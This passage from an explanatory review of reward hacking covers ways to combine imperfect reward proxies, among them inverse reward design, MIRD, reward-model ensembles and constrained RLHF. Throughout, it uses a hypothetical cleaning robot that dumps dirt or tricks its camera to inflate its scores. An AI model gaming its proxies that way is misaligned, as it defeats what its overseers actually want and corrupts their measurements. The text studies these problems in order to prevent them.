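A robot that maximises the sum will dump its dirt, because the dirt signal has much larger numbers than the other two. The company can fix this by rescaling each signal so that the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 1:

| | Clean | Dump and re-vacuum | Roam |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
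| Dirt entering the bin | 0.29 | 1 | 0 |
| Area covered | 0.63 | 0 | 1 |
| Fall in visible dust | 1 | 0.14 | 0 |
| Sum | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1 |
| Lowest score | 0.29 | 0 | 0 |

Cleaning now has both the highest total score and the highest minimum score. A robot trained only on the dirt proxy would dump dirt, and one trained only on the area proxy would roam, so combining the proxies has corrected those two.

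Suppose the camera adds up every fall in visible dust and ignores every rise, and the robot tips out its bin in front of the camera. Dumping scores 20 on the camera signal. After rescaling, the sums are 1.28 for cleaning, 2 for dumping and 1 for roaming, so the robot dumps. The worst-score rule still picks cleaning, but only because a robot that stays beside its own pile of dirt covers little ground. If it dumps in a different room each time and covers an area of 7, dumping also has the highest worst score, so the worst-score rule picks it too.

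The worst-score rule works under a simple condition. Let m(π) be the lowest proxy return of policy π and J(π) its true return. If m(π) is never higher than J(π), then the policy π⁺ that the rule picks satisfies

J(π⁺) ≥ m(π⁺) ≥ m(π) for every policy π

In the original table, the lowest proxy returns are 6, 1 and 1, and none is higher than the corresponding true return. Under this condition, the rule guarantees a true return of at least 6. But if the robot can trick the camera and the company doesn't measure area, dumping's lowest proxy return is 20 and its true return is 3. The condition also requires proxies on the same scale as the true objective, and the company can't check it without knowing the true returns.

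Rescaling can create ties, however. Before the bin could tip, the robot could only clean or roam. Cleaning was worst on area and roaming was worst on the other two signals, so both had a lowest rescaled score of 0 and the rule ranked them equally. Adding the rescaled scores would have correctly favored cleaning, 2 to 1.

### What a written reward is evidence of

Disagreement can also come from a single proxy. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, but only in the environment she wrote it for. She probably kept the reward because the robot behaved well when she tested it there. Any other reward that would have produced the same behavior there could equally be the one she meant.

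Their model of the designer is

P(proxy | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true return of the behavior that the proxy produces in the training environment)

where β measures how good she is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then turns the proxy into a probability distribution over possible true rewards.

For example, when the company wrote its reward for dirt entering the bin, the bin couldn't tip. A reward for dirt entering minus dirt leaving would have led to the same behavior, so the two are about equally likely to be what the company wanted. Suppose that with the new bin, dumping puts 30 units in and tips 27 out. Dumping is then worth 30 under the first reward and 3 under the second, while cleaning is worth 10 under both. A robot that maximises the average would still dump, because dumping averages 16.5. A robot that maximises the worst case would clean, because dumping could be worth only 3.

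Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' main example is a robot that has to reach a target in a grid world. The designer expects only dirt paths and grass, so her reward leaves out lava. The training map is 70% dirt and 30% grass, but the test map is 5% lava, and a robot that takes the reward literally may drive through it. Inverse reward design treats the right weight on lava as uncertain because the training map has no lava, and a worst-case planner then avoids it.

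Another version gives the robot two sensors that agree on every training map. On the test map, lava looks like grass to one sensor and like the target to the other. The written reward relies on one sensor, but a reward that relied on the other would have worked just as well in training. The cautious robot goes to a target that both sensors recognise.

In these experiments, the cautious robots ran into lava less often than robots that followed the proxy literally, even when the designer had no lava detector and the robot received only 50 raw numbers for each cell. The method did worse when the reward relied on a classifier that had categories only for the three familiar terrains, which could label a lava cell as the target. The environment changed between design and use, so this evidence applies directly to wrong rewards in changed environments. The robots planned their routes instead of learning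 by trial and error, so the experiments don't measure recovery time.

Worst-case planning also needs a reference point against which to measure value under each possible reward. Suppose action A is worth 6 under one reward and 3 under another, and action B is worth 2 and 4. A has the better worst case, 3 against 2. If we subtract B's value from both actions under each reward, A is worth 4 and −1, and B is worth 0 and 0. B now has the better worst case, although each reward still ranks the actions the same way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several reference points and got the best results from the average behavior in the training environment. They expect the right reference point to depend on the situation.

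### Combining rewards that conflict

Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan extended the idea in 2018 with divide-and-conquer reward design. The designer writes a separate reward for each training environment, and the method treats them all as evidence about one true reward. A company could write one reward for a carpeted office and another for a tiled one, without finding one that works in both. The two rewards can differ without conflicting, because each only has to be right for its own office.

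If the sources are independent, the standard way to combine them is to multiply the probabilities they give to each possible reward. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) explain in *Combining reward information from multiple sources* why this fails when a source is wrong and confident. In their example, Alice tells her robot that she wants avocado toast, but she nearly always eats cake. Suppose her words give toast a probability of 0.99, pasta 0.01 and cake 0, while her habits give cake 0.99, pasta 0.01 and toast 0. Multiplying leaves pasta as the only possibility, so the robot becomes certain that Alice wants pasta, even though both sources gave it a probability of only 0.01.

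They would rather have the robot become uncertain. Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), works from the behavior that each reward produces:

1. Pick a random fraction b between 0 and 1.
2. Simulate a set of runs in which a fraction b comes from an agent that follows one reward, and the rest from an agent that follows the other.
3. Find a single reward that would explain the whole set.
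4. Repeat with new values of b to get a distribution over rewards.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues list four desirable properties of such a distribution. It should include rewards that take each weight from one input or the other, in case each input has a few wrong weights. It should also include compromises between the two inputs. Where the inputs lead to the same behavior, the distribution should too, and where they lead to different behaviors, it should give each about equal probability.

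Compromises matter when the true reward lies between the input rewards. In one of their examples, an assistant can book a flight that costs $1 and takes nine hours, $2 and five hours, $6 and two hours, or $9 and one hour. The one-hour flight is best under a reward that mostly penalises time, and the nine-hour flight is best under one that mostly penalises cost. With equal penalties per dollar and per hour, the five-hour flight is best, but an agent optimising either input reward alone would not choose it.

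None of the seven methods compared has all four properties. The table shows three of the methods, including MIRD-IF, a variant that mixes the weights of the two inputs before simulating the runs.

| Property | Adding the rewards | MIRD | MIRD-IF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Takes each weight from either input | No | No | Yes |
| Covers compromises between weights | No | No | Yes |
| Keeps behavior on which the inputs agree | Only if they agree on all behavior | Yes | Only if every mix of their weights agrees |
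| Balances the two behaviors | No | Yes | Yes |

MIRD and MIRD-IF were tested in a small simulated kitchen, where a robot can turn flour into pasta, or into dough for cake or toast, and can't undo either step. One input reward function gives cake a reward of 3 and the other gives toast 3, while both give pasta 1. If both are right that pasta isn't the best choice, the robot should make dough and then wait for more information, as MIRD does. If each may have a wrong weight, pasta might be the best choice after all, so the robot should leave the flour alone, as MIRD-IF does. Which method is better depends on how far the designer trusts the points on which the input rewards agree.

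MIRD guarantees that following any reward in its distribution earns at least as much true return as following the worse of the two inputs. But this guarantee can be weak. With the tipping bin, the dirt reward leads to dumping and the area reward to roaming. Every reward in MIRD's distribution then leads to a mixture of the two, with a true return between 2 and 3, and none leads to cleaning, which is worth 10.

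### Ensembles of reward models

Most of the experimental evidence comes from language models. Developers often train a reward model, a network that predicts which answers people will prefer, and then train the language model to score well on it. Beyond some point in this training, the score keeps rising while the answers get worse, which researchers call over-optimisation.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested whether using five reward models would help. Human ratings are expensive, so they used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of people and trained much smaller models on its preferences. The five small models learned from the same data and differed only in their random seeds. The researchers combined the scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or

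mean − λ × variance

which penalises answers on which the models disagree.

In one test, the system generated up to 12,500 answers to each question and picked the one with the highest combined score. Every rule for combining scores improved the true score by up to about 30% over the average for a single reward model. With 25% of the training preferences deliberately reversed, the improvement was up to about 75% (the abstract gives 70%). Taking the mean then led to over-optimisation, but the two cautious rules did not.

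Over-optimisation was harder to prevent when training with PPO. The cautious rules reduced it, but eliminated it only when the researchers added a small penalty (a weight of 0.01) for moving away from the original language model. With a single reward model, the weight had to be 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered performance.

These results support using an ensemble, but the experiments tested an easy version of the problem. Coste and colleagues reversed preferences at random, and random errors tend to cancel out. Five models trained on the same data are also five estimates of one proxy. If people consistently prefer long answers to correct ones, all five models will learn that preference, and none will give a long wrong answer a low score.

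The weight on the disagreement penalty, λ, also has to be large enough. In the answer-selection tests, λ = 0.5 worked best. In the example with the tricked camera, the rescaled scores for cleaning have a mean of 0.43 and a variance of 0.02, and those for dumping have a mean of 0.67 and a variance of 0.22. With λ = 0.5, dumping still scores higher, 0.56 to 0.42. The robot cleans only if λ is above about 1.2, and the company can't learn this from the proxies.

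According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026), *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) found that ensembles help more when their members already differ before they learn from human preferences, though every member still shared some errors. Greater differences between members can require more resources. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles that use fewer resources because their members share one large network and have separate final layers, but it cites a comparison in which members with more extensive changes of their own were better at preventing reward hacking.

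*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies the worst-case rule to direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. The method derives an implied reward from each of several language models, subtracts an average over other data for the same prompt, and takes the lowest result. The subtraction gives the rewards a common reference point, which worst-case planning needs.

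### Errors that disagreement can't reveal

Afrin and Shihab explain mathematically why ensembles help only so much. Suppose each judge's error is the sum of a shared part c and an individual part u, all independent of one another. With J judges,

variance of the average error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J

Low disagreement isn't evidence that an ensemble is right, because its judges can share an error. Suppose each judge's error is the sum of a shared part, c, and an independent part, u. Four judges with Var(c) = 4 and Var(u) = 0.4 have a disagreement of only 0.3, but their average error has a variance of 4.1. Four other judges with Var(c) = 0 and Var(u) = 4 have a disagreement of 3, and their average error has a variance of 1. The second panel disagrees ten times as much, but its error variance is about a quarter as large.

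If the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ, then J judges are worth

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, four judges are worth 1.6, and no number of them is worth more than 2. Afrin and Shihab measured four real language-model judges and found them worth about 1.5.

No calculation on the scores alone can reveal an error that all the proxies share. Suppose all three of the company's proxies score the loading bay 5 points above the corridors. The loading bay may really be worth 5 points more, or it may be worth the same and all three proxies may overrate it by 5. The scores are identical in both cases, so the company needs evidence other than the scores to tell which is true.

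The harder a system searches for high scores, the more it can exploit a shared error. For the best-scoring of K answers, Afrin and Shihab prove that the average overstatement is at most

√(2v log K)

apart from any constant offset, where v is a bound on how widely the combined error varies. Suppose each judge's error is Gaussian with variance 1 and K is 32. The limit is 2.6 for one judge, 2.1 for four judges with ρ = 0.5, and 1.3 for four independent judges. Raising K to 1,024 makes every limit about 1.4 times as large.

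They also tested several ways of combining five judges on school-level maths problems. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and the judges' combined score determined which one to use. The mean picked a correct answer for 10.0% of the 120 test problems. Taking the lowest score and penalising disagreement each reached 10.8%, a difference well within the margin of error. A perfect judge would have reached about 37%. Using five judges instead of one improved accuracy by 2.8 percentage points on average and reduced how much the scores overstated quality.

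This test is narrow, since the language model solved only 3% of the problems per attempt and the judges selected answers without training it. A cautious rule may matter more when there are more answers to choose from, such as the 12,500 that Coste and colleagues used. Still, the test gives no reason to expect the worst-score rule to beat a plain average when the judges share errors. GX-Chen and colleagues likewise found that cautious rules did worse than their own method when some judges were wrong.

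Disagreement may also be a poor guide to the errors it could in principle reveal. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving in which an ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its error, and choosing new training examples by disagreement worked no better than choosing them at random.

### Signals of different kinds

Proxies of different kinds should share fewer errors than copies of one model. Jiang and colleagues tested a version of this idea with a proxy reward and occasional corrections to the agent's actions. In the Atari game Boxing, an agent scored 2.0 when trained on the proxy alone, 25.0 when trained on the corrections alone, and 61.5 when trained on both, close to the 66.1 scored by the program that supplied the corrections.

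The Atari results are weaker evidence that errors cancel out than they seem. The correcting program had learned from the same rewards that served as the proxy, so it had no separate information about what the designer wanted. It was a better player, and its advice helped the agent learn faster.

A driving simulation gives better evidence, because the correcting program had learned from a different reward than the agents. Agents that used both signals reliably matched the program's driving under several imperfect proxies, while agents that used only the proxy often ended up driving poorly. In a test with a real person, an agent received 500 corrections and a proxy that only penalised crashes. It drove faster than an agent that only imitated the corrections, and it crashed in 22% of its drives, compared with 41% for the imitator. Jiang and colleagues leave open what conditions the two signals'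 errors must meet for the combination to help.

### Stopping before a proxy fails

A proxy is often useful up to a point. More dirt in the bin is a good sign until there is more than a dirty building could produce. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) look for the point beyond which raising the proxy score makes true performance worse, and train the agent to reach that point without passing it.

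In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-2, a small language model, to continue everyday conversations. One proxy measured how closely the model's wording matched a human reply, and the other measured whether its reply had the same intent as the human one, such as asking a question. The researchers used an average of other automatic measures as the true objective. Training on either proxy alone first improved the true score and then lowered it. The best stopping points changed when the researchers considered both proxies together, because the proxies were correlated.

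Their most successful method keeps the model as close as possible to its original form while bringing each proxy to its target. The weight on each proxy changes during training according to

target − current return

so it rises while the return is too low and falls while it is too high. It can even become negative, which pushes the proxy score back down. With targets of 10 for dirt, 6 for area and 8 for visible dust, the cleaning robot would lose by dumping, because a dirt score of 30 is far above the target.

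The method outperformed PPO with fixed weights and was more stable when training lasted three times as long. But setting its targets 10% too high or too low made the results worse, and finding them required measuring the true objective repeatedly. A faster version finds the targets during a single training run, but it still has to measure the true objective along the way. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapts the approach to a single learned reward model and also uses a more trusted model to find the target.

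The targets can go out of date when the environment changes. If builders fill the office with plaster dust, a robot that cleans well may collect 25 units of dirt a day, and a target of 10 would make it leave most of the dust on the floor. None of the language-model experiments tested such a change.

### The argument from biology

Kurth-Nelson, Sullivan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Dynamic diversity is the answer to proxy failure* that animals seem to manage with many imperfect goals. They were replying to an article by John and colleagues on how proxies fail in brains and societies. They regard hunger, thirst and the urge to mate as proxies for evolutionary fitness. Separate brain circuits serve these often conflicting goals, and another region arbitrates between them. An animal gets into trouble when a single goal takes over, as in addiction.

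Kurth-Nelson and colleagues extend the argument to groups. People who first work on a problem alone and then combine their solutions do better than people who communicate throughout, because constant contact makes their ideas alike. In a population of programs that play rock-paper-scissors, one that always plays rock loses to one that always plays paper, which loses to one that always plays scissors, which loses to the one that always plays rock. A varied population forces its members to find strategies that are actually better. Kurth-Nelson and colleagues conclude that proxies should be diverse, keep changing, and have periods of separate development.

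The article is a short commentary with no experiment, and its examples don't prove its main causal claim. Animals with many goals also differ from artificial agents in other ways. More importantly, evolution has selected among combinations of goals according to the true objective for millions of years. Animals whose hunger and thirst were badly balanced left fewer offspring. The proxies a company chooses haven't gone through such selection, so the company can't assume that they will balance each other.

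Hunger also fades after a meal, so the biological examples may be better evidence for using signals that lose value as the agent satisfies them than for using conflicting signals in general.

### The combination rule is a proxy too

Whatever rule the company uses to combine the proxies, the result is a single score for each policy, which the robot maximises. The lowest of three rewards at each step is itself a reward, so the theorem of Skalse and colleagues applies to it as to any single proxy. Combining proxies therefore can't, in general, rule out reward hacking and can only make harmful policies harder to find.

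How much harder several proxies are to exploit than one depends on how much their errors overlap. Suppose the robot could exploit its proxies in 10,000 ways, and each proxy misses 10% of them. If the errors are independent, three proxies together miss 0.1%, or about ten. If half of the exploits that get past one proxy get past all three, 500 remain. The robot needs to find only one of these, and a more capable robot will search more thoroughly. Ten exploits are still better than 1,000 if the robot's search is limited or if someone checks the results before it finds one.

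A worst-score rule protects against a signal that reads too high, but a signal that reads too low can make the robot reject a good policy, even when nobody is trying to exploit the proxies. If the area sensor breaks and gives cleaning a score of 0.5 instead of 6, cleaning has the lowest worst score in the original table, and the robot will dump or roam. Because a single low score can rule out a policy, adding more proxies increases the chance that a faulty one will rule out the best policy.

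Caution also discourages the exploration a robot needs after its environment changes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold just as it avoids lava.

Suppose the robot's usual round is worth 10 a day. The builders open a new wing, which is worth 20 a day according to the dust signal and 2 according to the complaint signal. One signal is right, and the company thinks either is equally likely to be. A worst-case robot never enters the wing and earns 1,000 over 100 days. If the robot instead spends one day there and an inspector then reports which signal was right, it earns an average of 11 on the first day and 15 a day after that, or 1,496 in total.

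The result depends on the inspector's information. Without it, a robot that always worked in the wing would average 1,100 but might earn only 200. The company can also risk the trial because it loses only 8 units on a bad day in the wing. If the wing might wreck the robot, the inspector should go in first.

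## Rewards and training mixtures that change over time

The company could give the robot one reward that adapts instead of combining several fixed proxies. A program might tune the reward over many simulated training runs, or the reward might change while the robot works.

### The best reward for a limited learner

The idea goes back to the optimal reward problem. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) showed that an agent can do better even at a simple task if it learns from a reward other than the task's own.

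Suppose the cleaning robot starts a shift of 1,000 steps beside a pile of dust that earns it a reward of 1 for every step it spends there. A loading bay five steps away, past four empty places, earns it 10 a step. The robot is short-sighted, with a discount factor of γ = 0.5. Staying is worth 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 to it, and going to the bay is worth 10 × 0.5⁴/(1 − 0.5) = 1.25. Even if it knows the whole map, it stays and collects a total reward of 1,000.

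Now the company adds a bonus of 2 for the first visit to each new place in a shift. The walk to the bay is worth 2 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.0625) + 1.25 = 5.125, so the robot sets off. The bonuses run out when it reaches the bay, but the bay's reward keeps it there, and it collects 9,960 in task reward over the shift.

A far-sighted robot with γ = 0.99 values the bay at about 961 and the dust pile at 100, so it needs no bonus to choose the bay. The best reward therefore depends on the learner as well as the goal. Potential-based shaping wouldn't help the short-sighted robot, because shaping preserves the ranking of policies at the robot's own discount factor, which puts the dust pile above the bay.

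Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, state the problem formally. Let η stand for the settings of the reward that the agent learns from. A lifetime runs from the agent's random starting policy to the end of its training, over many episodes. The designer wants the η that maximises

J(η) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the task rewards that the agent collects over its lifetime while learning from the other reward. The average is over tasks, starting policies and everything that chance affects along the way.

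The task reward serves as the true objective here, so someone has to measure it over whole lifetimes. In practice, the company would have to tune the reward in simulation and rely on the simulation resembling the building.

### A reward tuned on repeated changes

Zheng and colleagues used a neural network to compute a reward at each step from the agent's whole history, including earlier episodes. The agent started from a random policy and learned only from this network's rewards. Meanwhile, the program calculated how a small change to the reward network would have altered the agent's policy, and through it the task reward, and then adjusted the network to increase the lifetime return. Tracing the effect through thousands of policy updates would take too many computing resources, so the program traced a limited number and used a second network to estimate the task reward over the rest of the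 lifetime.

One of their tasks had three objects. Object B always gave a reward of −0.5, while A and C gave 1 and −1 and swapped values every 250 episodes. A lifetime lasted 1,000 episodes, so it included three swaps. New agents that learned from the tuned reward recovered quickly after each swap. Agents that learned from the task reward, with or without a bonus for novelty, took longer to recover.

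A few episodes before the swap at episode 500, the tuned reward for the behavior the agent had settled on turned negative, and the agent's policy became more random. The agent was therefore likely to try the newly valuable object sooner after the swap.

But the swaps came on a fixed schedule, and the program had tuned the reward over many lifetimes with that schedule. If the builders arrived at episode 310 instead, the reward would not be tuned to loosen the policy before they came. It might still help afterwards, since the network receives the task rewards and could respond when they drop. The experiment included no irregular swaps, so it doesn't show how much of the quick recovery came from anticipation and how much from reaction.

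Another of their tasks suggests how a tuned reward could hinder adaptation. The agent had to find a hidden goal that stayed in the same place for a lifetime of 200 episodes. The tuned reward encouraged the agent to visit new places until it found the goal, then to return there without exploring further. This worked better than a bonus based on visit counts, which kept distracting the agent after it had found the goal. However, the tuned reward relied on a single goal that never moved. If the goal moved halfway through the lifetime, the tuned reward would probably discourage the search the agent needed, while the visit-count bonus would at least keep it looking.

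A reward also affects behavior only through further learning. On the three-object task with fixed values, Zheng and colleagues compared their method with RL², which trains a network over many lifetimes to adapt its own behavior. RL² did well from the start and performed better overall. But when the experimenters swapped left with right and up with down, RL² did badly and fell behind the other method because its policy had the old controls built in. New agents could still learn from the tuned reward because it depended on where they ended up, not on which action they took. The reward also worked for agents with four extra diagonal moves and for agents that used Q-learning. However, these agents all learned the new controls from scratch, so the experiment didn't test changing the controls on an agent that had already learned the old ones.

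### Learned weights between rewards

A more limited approach keeps the signals fixed and learns only the weight between them. *Meta-learning Adaptive Intrinsic Reward Weighting for Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (Ziki, 2025) did this for a task reward and a curiosity reward based on the agent's error in predicting its observations. At each step, a network took both rewards and the agent's action as input and output a weight λ between 0 and 1 for curiosity.

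As in Chen and colleagues' Atari tests, the best fixed weight varied by task. Of 16 fixed weights, the best was 0.001 in a grid world where the agent had to unlock a door and 0.01 in a large empty room where it had to reach a goal. Using the empty room's weight on the door task made performance significantly worse, but using the door task's weight in the empty room made no significant difference.

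Ziki trained the weighting network on these two tasks with an evolutionary method, which tries random variations of the network and moves towards the better ones. Each variation was scored by the total task reward that a new agent collected while training with it. Ziki then used the finished network to train agents on new tasks. On one, where the agent had to unlock a door and pick up an object, the final score averaged 0.284 over 30 agents (95% confidence interval 0.193 to 0.389), about a hundred times as high as with tuned fixed weights.

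The ratio is so large mainly because the fixed-weight agents had learned almost nothing in their 5 million steps, and were not significantly better statistically than PPO without a curiosity reward. The network also needed access to the agent's actions. A version that saw only the two rewards scored 0.000 on the same task, and 0.012 instead of 0.533 on a set of tasks with a goal behind a locked door. Ziki suggests that the network can tell what kind of task the agent faces from actions such as unlocking a door. The new tasks used the same actions as the old ones and stayed the same throughout each agent's training, so the experiments tested transfer between tasks, not recovery from a change.

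Ziki also describes an earlier search by Alet and colleagues, who tried 2,500 formulas for combining the two rewards on a simulated moon landing. The winner was

[(1 + c − t/T) · c + (t/T) · r] / (1 + c)

where c is the curiosity reward, r is the task reward and t/T is the fraction of the agent's lifetime that has passed. At the start, the formula reduces to c, so only curiosity counts. At the end, it gives (c² + r)/(1 + c). A mildly surprising observation with c = 0.1 then adds only about 0.01 if there is no task reward, but a very surprising one with c = 1 adds 0.5. In principle, a late change to the environment could therefore revive the agent's exploration if it was surprising enough.

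### Rewards that evolve with a population

The methods so far tune a reward before the agent uses it. *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (Bailey, 2025) instead let rewards change during use. Simulated creatures ate plants, reproduced and died, and learned continuously with PPO. Their reward was a weighted sum of food eaten, offspring, pain and four kinds of currency, including coins. The coins were useless, but Bailey initially gave them a weight of 0.3, the same as food, so the creatures learned to collect them. The supply then rose steadily from 10 coins every ten seconds to more than 100, so the creatures spent their time collecting coins instead of eating and breeding.

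When a creature gave birth, it compared the reward it had accumulated from each source with an inherited expectation for its age. For example, if it had received more from coins than expected, its offspring inherited a slightly higher weight on coins and a higher expectation. If it had received less, both went down. Only the weight on pain stayed fixed. The table shows how many populations survived.

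| Condition | Fast rise in coins | Slow rise in coins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No learning, fixed reward | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Learning, fixed reward | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Learning, changing reward | 10 of 12 | 8 of 10 |
| Learning, changing reward, evolving bodies | 0 of 12 | 9 of 12 |

Learning with a fixed reward delayed the collapse but never prevented it, because the creatures were still learning to pursue coins. When the reward could change, the average weight on coins fell to about 0.04.

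The weight fell because creatures that collected fewer coins had more offspring. The inheritance rule alone could have made the problem worse, since with more coins on the ground, many mothers collected more than expected and passed on higher weights. Survival served as the true objective, and the information about which weights worked came from creatures dying. A company can't use this method with a single robot, and even with a hundred it might not be willing to lose those with the wrong reward.

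Populations also had to adapt before the damage wiped them out. When coins were mildy poisonous and their supply rose slowly, 9 of 12 populations survived. When coins were strongly poisonous and their supply rose fast, all 12 died out, after an average of about 5,000 seconds. In another test, Bailey introduced coins that gave energy and made reproduction more likely to a population that had never seen coins. The weight on coins began to rise after about 2,000 seconds and took 15,000 seconds to reach its maximum, 75 times a creature's initial maximum lifespan.

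Making coins beneficial also lowered the weight on food in populations that already collected coins, from 0.3 to 0.13 when the benefit was strong and to 0.04 when it was weak. Those populations all survived, but they would be in danger if the coins disappeared and they had to rely on plants again.

### Rewards relative to expectation

Bailey's creatures used expectations to change their weights. A designer can also put the expectation into the reward, so that the agent learns from the difference between what it gets and what it expected. Suppose the robot's usual route has earned 10 a day for months, but earns only 6 after the builders leave. The robot has never tried the other route, which it values at 0. With the ordinary reward, the usual route's value drops towards 6 and the robot keeps using it. With the comparison, the first day's reward is 6 − 10 = −4. If the robot maximises only the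 current day's reward and learns quickly, the usual route's value falls below 0 and the robot tries the other route.

Comparing rewards with a moving standard might seem to invite drift, since a robot that always works badly would come to expect little and stop being disappointed. Some algebra shows that this needn't happen. Let the expectation e move half of the way towards the actual reward each day. The discounted return on the comparison is then

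Σₜ γᵗ(rₜ − eₜ) = [(1 − γ)/(1 − γ/2)] Σₜ γᵗrₜ − e₀/(1 − γ/2)

The last term is the same for every policy, and the first is the ordinary return times a positive number. If γ is less than 1, the comparison therefore gives policies the same ranking as the ordinary reward and affects only how the agent learns. Its drawback is that it shrinks the differences between policies, to 18% of their ordinary size when γ is 0.9. The agent should also receive its current expectation as an input, just as an agent with a novelty bonus should receive its visit counts.

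If the ordinary reward is the dust proxy, the comparison keeps all of that proxy's mistakes. It can make a robot abandon a route that has stopped collecting dust, but the robot will still optimize only for dust.

### When the training mixture shifts

The training signal can also change because the developer alternates between several signals. For example, language model developers may switch between reinforcement learning on coding problems and training on worked examples of helpful answers. The result can match training on a weighted sum of the objectives or reflect only the last one, depending on how fast the developer alternates between them.

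For example, suppose a model has a single adjustable number. Objective A pulls it towards 1, objective B pulls it towards −1, and each training step covers a tenth of the remaining distance. If the objectives alternate at every step, the number settles between about −0.05 and 0.05, close to the best compromise. If they alternate every 50 steps, it swings between −0.99 and 0.99, and each phase almost completely erases the effect of the one before.

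A real network has more options, because it can behave differently in different contexts. A conjecture from 2026 is that the outcome depends mainly on whether the model can tell the phases apart and how much skill they share:

| | Phases easy to tell apart | Phases hard to tell apart |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Much shared skill | One general strategy | One general strategy |
| Little shared skill | Separate strategies, chosen by context | Repeated overwriting |

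Suppose the company trains the cleaning robot for quiet work in some weeks and for thorough work in others. Both kinds of week reward finding the way around the building, so the robot should keep that skill through every switch. But quiet and thorough cleaning conflict, so without a cue to tell the phases apart, each phase would partly overwrite what the robot learned in the last. If quiet weeks always involve daytime work and thorough weeks always involve night work, the robot can learn a separate routine for each and choose by the light outside. However, a robot with separate routines may behave well when the company tests it by day and quite differently at night.

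The conjecture has no formal model, and critics have disputed several parts. One objection is that separate strategies aren't a distinct outcome, because "be quiet by day and thorough by night" is itself a general strategy. Its proponents accept that the categories can overlap and nest. Another objection is that training does little to preserve separate strategies unless the phases overlap or recur. If quiet training happens only once, nothing in the later training rewards the model for keeping the quiet strategy. The proponents reply that they meant phases that alternate repeatedly. A third criticism is that the conjecture leaves out how long each phase lasts, which decided the outcome in the example with one number. The proponents would count this as part of the pressure to share skills, since frequent switches make it inefficient to relearn everything each time.

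An experiment on prediction tasks supports the point about speed. Effiezal Aswadi, Britton and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Task Diversity*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to continue sequences of number pairs. Each sequence followed a hidden rule,

y = t · x + noise

where t is a list of numbers that defines the task. The model could memorise the tasks in its training set and work out which of them a sequence came from. Or it could learn ridge regression, a general method that estimates t from the sequence itself.

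For example, suppose t is a single number, the training tasks are t = 1 and t = −1, and the noise has a variance of 0.25. Given x = 1 and y = 0.9, a model that has memorised the tasks estimates t at almost exactly 1. Ridge regression gives 0.9/(1 + 0.25) = 0.72, which is less accurate if t is 1. If a new task has t = 3 and the model is given x = 1 and y = 3, memorisation still gives 1, while ridge regression gives 2.4.

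Earlier research found that models memorise when there are few training tasks and generalise when there are many. Effiezal Aswadi and colleagues changed the tasks during training, either by a small random amount at every step or by replacing each one at random times. The faster the tasks changed, the fewer the model needed at any one time to generalise. With 32 tasks and little or no change, the model kept updating what it had memorised to match the current set throughout training. When the tasks changed faster, it moved towards ridge regression. Training became unstable when there were very few tasks and they changed very fast.

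In the conjecture's terms, tracking the current tasks resembles repeated overwriting, and ridge regression is one general strategy. The experiment tested only part of the conjecture, because every task had the same form and the researchers didn't vary how easily the model could tell the phases apart. Part of the effect may come from the number of tasks, since a model with 32 tasks that are each drawn 1,000 times sees 32,000 in all. Effiezal Aswadi and colleagues suggest that training may favor stable solutions as well as simple ones, since a general method doesn't need to change when the tasks do.

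The model received no reward and took no actions, so the result may not hold for the cleaning robot. If it does, switching quickly between many variations of a building during training should prepare the robot for a new layout better than training for a long time in each, though the robot would perform somewhat worse in any one building.

### Updating the reward and the tasks together

Some recent systems change the reward and the tasks deliberately while the agent trains. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RLAnything*, trained language models to operate a computer, play text-based household games and write code. A second model, the reward model, judged each step the agent took. For the computer and game tasks, each step received the reward

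R = O + (S₁ + S₂ + S₃)/3

where O is 1 if the whole attempt succeeded and −1 if it failed, and S₁, S₂ and S₃ are three judgments of the step, each 1 or −1. The reward model learned at the same time. A judgment S earned it R × S, so it gained by agreeing with the combined verdict.

Suppose an attempt fails, but two of the three judgments of a step are approvals. Then R is −1 + 1/3 = −0.67. Each approval gets a reward of −0.67 and the disapproval gets 0.67, so the reward model learns to disapprove of such steps. If all three are approvals, R is 0 and the reward model learns nothing from that step. The judgments can cancel the outcome's effect on R but not reverse it, which limits how far the reward model can drift. However, good steps in failed attempts tend to get low scores.

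The system also adjusted the difficulty of the tasks. Another language model made a task harder if the agent succeeded more than 80% of the time and easier if it succeeded less than 20% of the time. To rewrite the task, the model used a summary of the mistakes that the reward model had found. The table shows success rates on the kinds of tasks used in training and on other kinds.

| What changed during training | Computer, familiar | Computer, other | Games, familiar | Games, other |
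| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (before training) | 40.4% | 16.1% | 39.0% | 44.9% |
| Agent | 48.3% | 19.8% | 51.1% | 59.3% |
| Agent and reward model | 49.6% | 20.0% | 55.6% | 61.8% |
| Agent, reward model and tasks | 52.1% | 21.3% | 60.2% | 63.6% |

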